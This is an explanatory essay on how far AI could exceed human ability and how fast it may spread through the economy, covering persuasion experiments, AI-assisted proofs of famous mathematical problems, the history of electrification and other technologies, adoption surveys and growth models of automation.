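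Shared experience could help with knowledge that nobody wrote down. Copies of the same system can exchange what they learn directly, so if one discovers why a certain alloy cracks, the copies in every other factory could know at once. If AI now has to learn by doing, as Narayanan argues, copies that pool their lessons would learn faster from the same amount of use. But Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of someone else's decisions can be too little to learn how to make them. A log may show that a manager slowed the machines before the cracking stopped, but not whether the slower speed was the reason.

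An AI can also move from one computer to another, including a more energy-efficient one, which slightly eases the limit on physical resources. None of these advantages changes a law or makes people willing to let a machine decide. They may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world partly because they communicate so slowly and have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange everything it knows might never need to compress it. Training on human writing seems to give AI models at least some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

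### The ceilings

Some limits would apply to any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list several, and the most basic come from physics. Signals can't travel faster than light. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer that erased a billion billion bits every second would need at least 0.003 watts. Real computers use vastly more than this minimum.

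Experiments run in real time unless a computer can simulate them precisely enough, and nobody can yet simulate a whole human body or an economy that precisely. An AI also can't calculate results that depend on facts that are unmeasured or only roughly measured. Even AIXI, the theoretical best possible agent in Legg and Hutter's work, has to learn from experience what kind of world it is in.

Computational complexity concerns problems that take too long to solve. A computer may need far too long to find the shortest route through a thousand towns with known methods. But these limits usually apply to the worst case, and a delivery company can use a route that is nearly the shortest. Some of the limits are also conjectures. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, according to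 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Genewein and colleagues still call this a candidate refutation. If it holds, researchers were wrong about one of these limits.

Undecidability is a stricter limit, because no amount of time helps. Even an ASI would have no general way to tell whether a program eventually stops, which is why Legg and Hutter's score can't be calculated. But a programmer usually wants to know whether one particular program stops, and can often find out.

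These results prove that an ASI would not be all-powerful, but they don't show where its practical limits would be, because a proof that something is impossible rarely establishes how close anyone can get to it. The speed of light, for example, limits trains too, but they run far too slowly for it to matter. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that the known limits don't make it easy to tell whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. A critic who cites a limit against the claim that general AI is an exception has to show that the limit is low enough to matter soon. The strongest candidate is the time that real-world processes take, which already sets the pace of drug trials and crop experiments.

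### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think people who worry about it confuse capability with power, the ability to change the world. Human brains have changed little over the past few thousand years, but human power has grown enormously because people accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, it is fair to compare an AI with a person who has tools, including AI tools, and comparing it with an unaided brain proves little.

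The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it only partly weakens the claim that general AI is an exception to the limits of past technologies. The AI in the brake-lever factory doesn't have to seize power, since the owner has good reason to give it control of her machines. Power becomes a separate obstacle when other people have to agree, such as regulators, voters or a competitor who owns the only suitable land.

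It is also hard to compare an AI with people who use tools, because the AI may be one of those tools. If a person working with an AI does twice as well as the AI alone, people remain valuable and their number still limits output. If the pair does no better than the AI alone, the person is only passing on its work. Whether people's own contribution keeps rising therefore matters more than whether their performance with AI does.

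Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument is that people are already close to the ceiling in some important tasks, because the remaining error is mostly due to chance. They made two testable predictions. AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. It also would not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

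### Persuasion and forecasting

Persuasion has been tested more carefully. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers counted only the change in agreement beyond that group's. They offered cash prizes to the human persuaders and let the debaters choose the issues.

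| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the issues, after some 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 paid hours of research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
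| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual people was higher than the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

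The lead seems to have come from speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI was superhuman in Bostrom's speed sense but showed little sign of superhuman quality. Speed is still a real advantage, because a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down.

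In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

This evidence does not quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, because the prediction was about actions and the first three experiments measured opinions. Donating is an action and costs the donor money, but someone who gives a few pence to a children's charity may be glad they did. No one in the study was persuaded to do something plainly bad for themselves. The results are stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction than against the prediction itself. If trained people were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, an AI should not have beaten every group of them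 by four points or more. However, the evidence covers only typed conversations with paid volunteers, and a canvasser may do better in person.

The results also support the distinction between capability and power. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A persuader also has to reach people, and few would spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's political messages unless they were paid.

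Forecasting leaves less room for superhuman performance. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of an election win is 60 per cent. A perfect forecaster says 60 per cent and averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. It would take roughly 400 such questions to distinguish this difference from luck. But the 60 per cent reflects what forecasters can know, and a system that read or noticed more might justifiably say 90 per cent. The best achievable score may therefore be better for an AI than for a person.

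The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal online tournament in which entrants estimate the chances of future events. An AI system's win in one season is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction, but does not strictly refute it. Their prediction concerned geopolitical events, while the tournament mixes political questions with others. They also had in mind teams of trained forecasters with tools, who are stronger opponents than individuals entering alone. And the winner of a single season has usually had some luck. A series of wins over trained teams, on questions such as elections, would refute the prediction.

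### Mathematics

The other limits matter least in mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, supplier or permit. Checking one can also take little work, because mathematicians can write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A person then only has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. If AI were going to be superhuman anywhere, it would probably be in mathematics, and in 2026 it produced results on two of the field's most famous problems.

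The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute based one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, on them. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can. According to its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed smoothly from outside can develop such a breakdown, which is enough to settle the official problem. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean.

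People set the direction and supplied much of the method. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and gave groups of agents different versions to prove or disprove. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved other agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the outside force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI supplied the missing step. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same family of problems with Levent Alpöge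 of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had taken up their method after hearing of their progress. An OpenAI mathematician told Scientific American that the methods were similar but denied any influence. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

The proof passed the Lean check, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper, Hindustan Times reported. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the evidence for the code is much stronger than the evidence for the paper that was supposed to explain it.

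The second problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at certain points, and the hypothesis states that all of these points, apart from a known set of trivial cases, lie on a single line. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had already confirmed this for trillions of points. But there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could never prove the hypothesis.

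On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers spent the next day checking it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separate programs checked the logic. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is about as well checked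 as a computer-verified proof can be, but mathematicians have only begun to study its ideas.

Alpöge's part was substantial. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Claude had earlier tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new partial result.

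Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a paper on 20 November claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. That claim is less well established, because no one outside the team had reported checking it and they had not yet released a numerical certificate it depends on.

The two verified results are superhuman in the simplest sense, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find either. How far they exceed human ability is harder to judge. Many experts had spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no promising approach. A mathematician also chose the route to the Riemann proof, so the comparison is partly with people who used tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want. But a person who can't follow the decisive steps is no longer doing the hardest part of the work.

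The Navier–Stokes effort looks much like Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours ran for a total of up to 880,000 hours, about as many as one person would work in 440 years. OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. If that cost falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, the same run would cost several thousand dollars in five years.

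A third result gives the clearest support to the view that numbers can replace genius. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on firm mathematical foundations. A committee of physicists that OpenAI had assembled later accepted it. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. If he is right, the field needed more people of Balaban's ability, and copying could have supplied them. The other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, remains open and may need greater ability as well as greater numbers.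 Witten sees no comparable work to build on there and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", though he admits that he may be wrong.

These proofs have shifted the bottleneck from proving results to understanding the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who checked the Riemann proof on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*) that his colleagues have years of work ahead to understand how they can apply it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that having a proof is now quite different from understanding it. AI may well help explain the proofs too, but people still have to understand them if they want to use the ideas themselves.

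Neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the Riemann proof has any immediate practical use. Aircraft designers already rely on the Navier–Stokes equations, and real fluids are made of molecules, so they never reach infinite speed. A superhuman result in medicine would matter far more to the economy, but medicine has nothing like Lean, which let volunteers check 17 million lines of proof in about a day.

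## How fast earlier technologies spread, and how fast AI is spreading

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. People who expect AI to spread slowly rely on this delay more than on any other historical example. If factory owners waited because they had too few engineers and managers, AI that could do such work might have shortened the delay. It would have helped much less if they were waiting for cheaper power or for old buildings to wear out.

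### Why the electric factory took so long

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) tried to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly despite a wave of advances in microelectronics, communications and biotechnology. He compared this with the early years of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. At the turn of the twentieth century, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David's figures as repeated in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. In a longer version of the argument, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

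Devine (1983) describes the move from steam to electricity as perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use. Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80 per cent of mechanical power. By 1929, electric motors provided about 78 per cent. So the standard example of a slow transition looks fairly quick when measured from 1900 instead of 1884, when a factory first used an electric motor.

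The productivity gains came late, then quickly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1 per cent a year in American manufacturing for some three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade it rose about 76 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the private economy as a whole and 14 per cent on farms. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. The paper borrows the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which raises everything together, and growth like mushrooms, which appear here and there for unrelated reasons. Growth in the 1920s was like yeast, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology that had finally begun to raise productivity.

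David and Wright attribute the delay partly to the price of electricity, which stayed high until about 1914–17. The real price of power from regional utilities then fell, and large power stations overtook factories' own generators. The change was partly political, as utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments and found it easier to raise money for regional networks.

But the pace was slow before the 1920s mostly because old factories still worked. Their owners could add electric motors without rebuilding, so many used "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that ran several machines. The larger gains required "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, with less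 carrying back and forth, and the owner could change one department without shutting down the rest.

Keeping an old factory was often the sensible choice. Suppose the owner of an old brake-lever factory spends $4 on labour, power and metal for each lever. A new electric factory would spend only $3, plus $1.50 per lever to pay for the building and machines. She would lose 50 cents a lever by switching, because she has already paid for the old factory. If the new factory's running costs fell to $2, its total would be $3.50, and switching would save her 50 cents a lever. So unless an improvement saves enough to cover the cost of new equipment, it makes sense to wait until the old equipment wears out.

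Electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the United States, but war and then legislation cut off the flow. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other, because an electrified plant was vulnerable to disruption and gained more from reliable, experienced staff. The 40-year lag is therefore a poor measure of electricity's natural pace, since the same motors might have raised productivity earlier or later in a different labour market.

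An unlimited supply of good engineers in 1900 would have removed only part of the delay. They could probably have worked out unit drive and the single-storey layout earlier, and built better power stations. But they would have had no authority over town governments, and they couldn't have made it profitable to abandon a sound building unless their new design was far better. That exception matters because people who expect AI to break with the past also expect it to be far better.

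### Steam, computers and the average lag

Steam power took longer to spread than electricity. Jason Crawford notes in *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* (2024) that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but steamships and locomotives came about a century later. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, and it used so much fuel that it was economical only where fuel was cheap, such as at a coal mine. At first, the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water upstream to turn a water wheel. Railways increased the number of horses for a time, because horses still had to carry goods between the station and the farm.

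Much of this delay came from the engine itself, which needed a century of improvement before it could do the later jobs. This suggests that AI may take a long time to become reliable at everything people do. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI would spread after that, which is what the exception claim is about.

Computers are a closer comparison, since they also process information. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper by David, considers three explanations. Statisticians may have missed some of the gains, people may have expected too much, or firms may have needed time to learn and to make further inventions. David argues that a new general-purpose technology is likely to produce all three effects. American productivity growth did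 speed up in the mid-1990s but slowed again about a decade later. David defended the comparison between computers and electricity against sceptics who saw little in common between them, though he had granted in 1989 that it would have many limitations if taken very literally.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn made the broadest measurements of adoption. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

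This figure measures the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a particular country, averaged over rich and poor countries. It leaves out most of the American factory owner's long wait, which came after arrival. Similarly, a country can get telephones early and still have very few of them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

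By the first measure, AI has almost no lag, since a new model can be available in most countries on the day of its release. The second measure matters more for output but is much harder to observe.

### Immigrants and new firms

In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that motors and computers are the wrong comparison for AGI because it would resemble labour more than capital. He defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. Experienced and enterprising immigrants find work without anyone redesigning the economy for them, because they look for an opening and learn what they need. AGI as he defines it could do the same.

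Forecasts of how fast AI will spread depend on what it is compared to. One reply to Crawford's essay points out that people who imagine AI as a new technology entering the economy will expect this to take decades, while those who imagine it as an educated and entrepreneurial immigrant will expect years, months or even weeks. Another reply describes a small case of very fast adoption. Its writer had been looking for artists to draw decorative capital letters for his website, Gwern.net, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. He gave up the search the night AI image generators became good enough. He no longer needed artists, so he didn't have to spend years working out how they could use AI. But he also had no staff to retrain, no regulator to satisfy and no customers who depended on the result.

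Most immigrants don't settle in as easily as the comparison suggests. A critic in the same discussion said that it is extremely rare for someone to arrive and soon be running an important desk at a large bank, and that picking up odd jobs is a much lower degree of integration. Immigrants also fit in partly because of arrangements that mostly don't exist for an AI: employers know how to judge a person's references, laws set out what a person may sign, and courts know what to do when a person commits fraud.

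Scale is an even bigger problem for the comparison with immigrants. Before 1914, a million arrivals a year added roughly 1% to the US population. If AI companies could copy their systems freely, they might add the equivalent of the whole workforce in a year, far faster than any country has absorbed immigrants. American voters and politicians did not accept even the much smaller inflow for long. If the comparison holds, adoption will be fast where the law allows it, but there is a serious chance that lawmakers will stop allowing it.

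The same idea works better with new firms. An old factory had to be rebuilt before it could use unit drive properly, but a new one could start with it. Similarly, a company that AI systems set up and staffed from the start would have no old departments to reorganise. It could take customers from slower competitors without needing those competitors to change.

How quickly this would change an industry depends on how fast the new firms grow. If they begin with 1 per cent of the market and double their share every year, they pass half in just under six years. If their share grows by a quarter each year, which would be very good for most businesses, they need almost 18. Growth would probably be fast in software, where a firm can serve more customers by renting more computers. A new hospital or steelworks needs land, equipment and permits, and its customers may have good reasons to stay with a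 supplier they trust.

### Past jumps in growth

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three main modes of growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. World output multiplied by a few hundred during each mode, and grew about a hundred times as fast in each as in the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode would begin within the next century, in which output might double in days.

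The predicted doubling time depends heavily on the starting growth rate. If the world economy grows at 3 per cent a year, it doubles about every 23 years, and growth a hundred times as fast would double it in a little under three months. Hanson's curve for the industrial mode rose faster than 3 per cent a year, so his predicted doubling time came out in days.

Three modes give only two changes between them, which is too few to learn much about the normal size of a jump, particularly when the output of prehistoric hunters is largely a guess based on their population. The pattern also doesn't show that there will be another jump, or that AI would cause it. Davidson's explanation of the Industrial Revolution as a one-off event fits the same history without predicting another jump.

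Crawford uses the same eras to argue for patience. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses that AI will take decades, though he considers sustained growth of over 10 per cent a year quite possible eventually. He and Hanson disagree partly because Hanson extrapolates how fast an economy grows once the new mode is established, while Crawford extrapolates how long it takes to get there, so both could be right.

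A transition that takes decades is also less reassuring than it sounds. One reader told Crawford that his reasoning implied human work might lose nearly all its economic value by the time a newborn finished graduate school. The reader also asked when the transition began. A two-decade transition would already be well under way if it started with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, but it would not have begun if it needs an invention that nobody has made yet.

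### Choosing the comparison

People can usually find a comparison that supports what they already expected, such as steam for a slow forecast, or immigrants or the smartphone for a fast one. The category of general-purpose technologies is not fixed either, so an average speed across them depends on who wrote the list. David and Wright describe a list by Richard Lipsey and colleagues that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and includes ways of organising work, such as mass production. They worry that the concept is getting out of hand, because history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

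It is more useful to ask what caused each delay and whether AI would face the same cause. Motors and computers are a good guide to AI that only helps a person do her job, because people still have to adapt it to new uses, as they did with those technologies. AI that replaces her and can work out its own new uses is closer to Byrnes's immigrant. The right comparison may therefore change as AI improves. Today's adoption figures are also limited evidence about AGI, since Byrnes wrote in 2025 that AGI in his sense did not exist. Both sides should expect current AI to spread slowly if it still needs people to install it.

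### AI's spread so far

People have started using AI much faster than they started using electricity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population. Electric lighting reached 3 per cent of homes after two decades. The comparison is uneven because each house had to be wired first, while most ChatGPT users already had a phone and an internet connection. AI has spread so quickly partly because electricity and computing spread before it.

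Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. About 18 per cent said yes in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. An older version of the question, which asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, drew lower figures, so combining the two series in one chart would show a false jump in AI use.

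McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 per cent.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | Released November 2022 | 800 million, October 2025 | Using it in a given week |
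| US Census Bureau | About 18%, November 2025 | About 22%, July 2026 | Any business use in the past two weeks |
| McKinsey, agents | 27%, 2025 | 40%, 2026 | A firm with over $1 billion in revenue is scaling agents |
| McKinsey, profit | About the same, 2025 | 37%, 2026 | Any reported effect on EBIT |

If the Census figure kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031. That date may be too late, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and faster in the middle. But half of all firms using AI would be a much weaker milestone than the one American factories passed around 1919, when electric motors supplied half of their mechanical power. A factory with one small motor added very little to that share. In the Census figure, a shop whose owner asked a chatbot to draft one letter counts the same as a company that has rebuilt its whole accounts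 department around AI. A closer match for the factory figure would be the share of work tasks that AI does, weighted by the time they used to take.

None of these surveys directly measures whether firms have reorganised work, the stage that Narayanan calls adaptation. McKinsey's question about scaling comes nearest, but a firm can give agents to thousands of employees without changing anyone's job, much as factories using group drive installed electric motors but kept their shafts and belts.

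The flat profit figure could mean that firms are still waiting for the benefits, but there are other possible explanations. Reorganisation costs money before it saves any, so profits could fall at first even in a firm that was doing everything right. Competition can also pass the gains to customers. If every maker of brake levers cuts its costs by a dollar and then its prices by a dollar, nobody's profit rises, although each factory has become more productive. A survey that only records whether there was any effect would also miss a firm whose gain had grown from small to large.

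### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change, because the product is already digital and a developer can often check code by running it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last. It suggests that people who expect fast progress might answer that AI developers can improve coding in the laboratory without waiting for the rest of the economy. An AI that became extremely good at coding might also develop general skills useful elsewhere.

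The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match.

A calculation shows how both numbers could be true. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent planning, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI increases the speed of writing code by 180 per cent, to 2.8 times the original, those 36 hours fall to about 13. The release then takes about 77 hours, so the same team can produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the increase would be only 56 per cent. The real division of hours may be quite different, and 180 per cent was the highest estimate. Coding activity can also rise without much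 benefit if AI makes more changes than a person would have needed to make.

He and colleagues found a gain at an earlier step. In their study of 802 developers, AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that other developers usually review before accepting. If a reviewer has ten hours a week and her requests rise from 20 to 40, her time for each falls from 30 minutes to 15. She can review less carefully, let the queue grow, or hand some of the reviewing to AI.

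These results show a bottleneck, but not how long it will last. In the early 1900s, someone could have correctly found that electric motors had so far done little for the output of most factories. AI can already review and test code to some degree, so the 64 hours in the example may shrink. If they do, releases should begin to catch up with coding activity. If AI becomes good at every technical step and releases still lag behind, the cause is probably people's decisions about what to build and whom to trust.

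The number of apps people download may be a more lasting limit, since people have only so much time for new ones. If developers release twice as many apps and users install the same number, the average app gets half as many installs. But download counts would not capture some of the most important effects. If firms come to have software made for themselves, as Narayanan guesses, those programs would never appear in an app store.

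### Whether AI could install itself

Another reply to Crawford is that fitting a new technology into a business takes a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, and until now people have had to do all of that work. If a factory needs 40,000 hours, ten engineers working 2,000 hours a year will take two years. A thousand copies of an equally skilled AI, working nonstop, could finish in less than two days. If AI reorganises AI research first, the AIs doing this work would also improve along the way.

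Reorganising a factory would take longer than two days, because the copies would have to wait for machines to arrive, for inspectors to visit and for the first batches of levers to fail. They would also need to learn how the factory works, and the people who know this best may expect to lose their jobs and so have little reason to explain it. Still, engineering hours are a large part of many projects, and removing them could shorten a lag of decades to one of years, at least where the other causes of delay are small.

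Cheap AI might weaken firms' motive to reorganise. American factories changed most in the decade when labour became expensive, and a firm that could add AI workers for almost nothing might not bother to redesign its offices. Competition from new firms would then matter more than reform within old ones.

The best evidence that AI can shorten the lag would come from following similar firms over time. If it can, each new generation of AI should take fewer months to go from purchase to changed work, and need fewer hours from the firm's staff and outside consultants. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning firms either an AI system that installs itself or the same system with a human team to install it. After a year, they could compare how long each firm took to fill an order, how many people the work needed and how many mistakes reached customers. More weekly users would show only that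 AI is easy to start using. High shares of AI-written code inside AI companies are also weak evidence, since those companies employ the people who know the systems best. It would be much stronger evidence if an insurance company or a hospital let AI reorganise a department and the work went faster with hardly any outside help.

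## What economic models say if AI can do all work, or nearly all

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them instant. The worker still needs the other ten, so she can finish ten times as many jobs as before. If AI also makes nine of the last ten hours instant, she can finish 100 times as many as she could without AI. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work instant, output can reach at most 1/(1 − p) times its old level. Going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output by ten, just as the first 90 per cent did, and going from 99 to 100 per cent removes the limit.

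These are upper limits. If AI does the 90 hours of work ten times as fast instead of instantly, the worker can finish only about five times as many jobs, and she needs customers for all of them. But the arithmetic shows why economists with similar models can reach very different forecasts, since much depends on whether and when the last few tasks stop needing people.

### How easily one input replaces another

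A whole economy is more flexible than a single job, because people can often get by with less of something scarce. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms reduce their use of one input relative to another when its relative price rises by 1 per cent.

For two inputs, A and B, with equal weights and an elasticity of σ, the usual formula for output is

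Y = (½ A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Let A be machine work and B be human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for output simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B). If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much machine work raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 2. With an elasticity of 1, output would have no upper limit, and a hundred times as much machine work would raise it tenfold.

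*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends this to any group of tasks. If machines start doing unlimited amounts of a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level.

| Share of costs before automation | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
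| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main figure. On that assumption, infinitely productive software would add less than 1 per cent to American output. AI that was infinitely productive at everything a remote worker could do on a computer would add about 19 per cent (they give 18).

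The second result is small partly because the assumption that "nothing else changes" leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they could all move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent, which is still far from an explosion. But the results are very sensitive to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.75, output could grow a thousandfold even with 10 per cent of work left to people. The argument from bottlenecks therefore holds only if the elasticity is low and there are some tasks that only people can do.

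The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good for past technology. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still, because the capital–labour figure also includes firms' ability to automate more tasks. But these estimates come from economies in which people did everything that machines couldn't, so they can be used to judge how much a shortage of human work matters but not to predict how long it will last.

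### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

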